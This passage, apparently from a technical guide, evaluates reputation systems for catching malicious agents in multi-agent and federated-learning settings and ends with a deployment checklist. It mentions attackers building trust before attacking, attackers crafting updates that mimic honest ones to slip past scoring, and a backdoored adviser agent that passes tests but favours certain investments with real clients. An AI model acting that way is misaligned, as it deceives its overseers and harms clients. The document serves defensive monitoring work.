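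New agents face a greater risk of being wrongly quarantined. Until an agent has done five tasks, DART averages over however many it has done. One complete failure on a first task gives an average of about 0.81, which is enough for permanent quarantine. If honest agents fail 10% of their tasks, about one in ten honest newcomers would be quarantined this way. Requiring five finished tasks before any quarantine would solve this.

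The short window may also explain how DART caught Beta so quickly. The attacks started in round 30 to give the malicious agents time to build trust, but Beta's reputation in that round was 0.50, its starting value. Beta may have done little or no work before it began attacking. If so, the two-round delay is weak evidence of how fast DART would catch a trusted agent that someone hijacks.

### A federated-learning simulation

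*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) tested a reputation score in a different setting, federated learning, where organisations train a shared model by sending changes to it, called updates, while keeping their data private. In the simulation, 20% of the 50 clients sent reversed updates from round 10 onwards.

Each client starts with a score of 1. The system compares the direction of the client's update with an average that leaves out extreme values, and halves the result if the update is unusually large or small. The score is an exponential moving average of these results, with λ = 0.9. Rahmati and Rahmati report that the system identified the attackers within 15 to 20 rounds. By round 30, the attackers' scores were below 0.3, while honest clients stayed above 0.85.

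The gap is wide enough that any τ between 0.3 and 0.85 would have separated the two groups in round 30. But the system only gives low-scoring clients less influence and doesn't flag them, so it never had to choose a τ, and the paper has no false-positive rate. Even if none of the 40 honest clients had been flagged, that would show only that the rate was below about 7%. The paper also doesn't explain how the server can score each client's update when the encryption hides that update from it.

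The delay cannot be compared with DART's because a training round and a DART round involve different amounts of work. Both papers acknowledge the same weakness. Rahmati and Rahmati note that an attacker who knows the scoring method could craft harmful updates that closely resemble honest ones.

BlockA2A has less evidence than either, because Zou and colleagues timed its flagging but didn't measure its accuracy.

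### Checklist for deployment and monitoring

Before the system's flags have any consequences, the operator should:

1. **Fix the rule.** Write down the scoring formula, τ, the minimum number of tasks and the definition of a failure, and don't change them during the test.
2. **Test enough honest agents.** Use at least 299, running on several models, for as many tasks as a real agent completes between reviews. Report newcomers and agents with hard jobs separately.
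3. **Test enough attackers.** Use at least 59 of each important type, including attackers that know the rule.
4. **Recalculate the precision.** Use the share of Byzantine agents expected in the real system, and repeat the calculation with a share ten times smaller.
5. **Check the evidence.** Give reviewers a sample of evidence packages without the labels, and count how often they identify the right agent and the right failure.
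6. **Rehearse the response.** Restrict a test agent, hear an appeal and restore its access, and measure what happens to everyone else's work.
7. **Run the system silently.** For a month or so, record the flags without acting on them, and give the flagged agents planted tasks to see which flags were right.

A system that passes its tests still needs monitoring. The *Systematic Survey* describes a financial adviser agent whose model contains a hidden trigger, a marker that appears only in the instructions used after deployment. The agent gives sound advice in every test, then favours certain investments with real clients. Planted tasks therefore have to run under the same conditions as real work. The survey also cites a finding that fewer than 20% of the company agent deployments studied had any monitoring of behaviour across sessions.

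Once the system is live, the operator should:

- **Track the honest failure rate.** If honest agents fail 10% of tasks, 1,000 planted tasks given to agents known to be honest should produce about 100 failures. More than 120 is a good reason to review τ.
- **Look into sudden changes in the number of flags.** A jump may come from one model's shared weakness, and a drop may mean that attackers have learned the rule.
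- **Count the flags that reviewers overturn.** In the example system, about 53% of flags would be wrong. A much higher share would mean that the test results no longer apply.
- **Audit agents without flags.** Appeals reveal false positives but not missed attackers. If thorough audits of 299 randomly chosen agents find no Byzantine ones, fewer than 1% of the unflagged agents are likely to be Byzantine.
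- **Keep the original baseline.** A reference period that moves forward can absorb a slow attack, so the operator should also compare current behaviour with the results of the first test.
- **Repeat the test after major changes.** These include a new scoring rule, a new evaluator, or a new model behind many of the agents.
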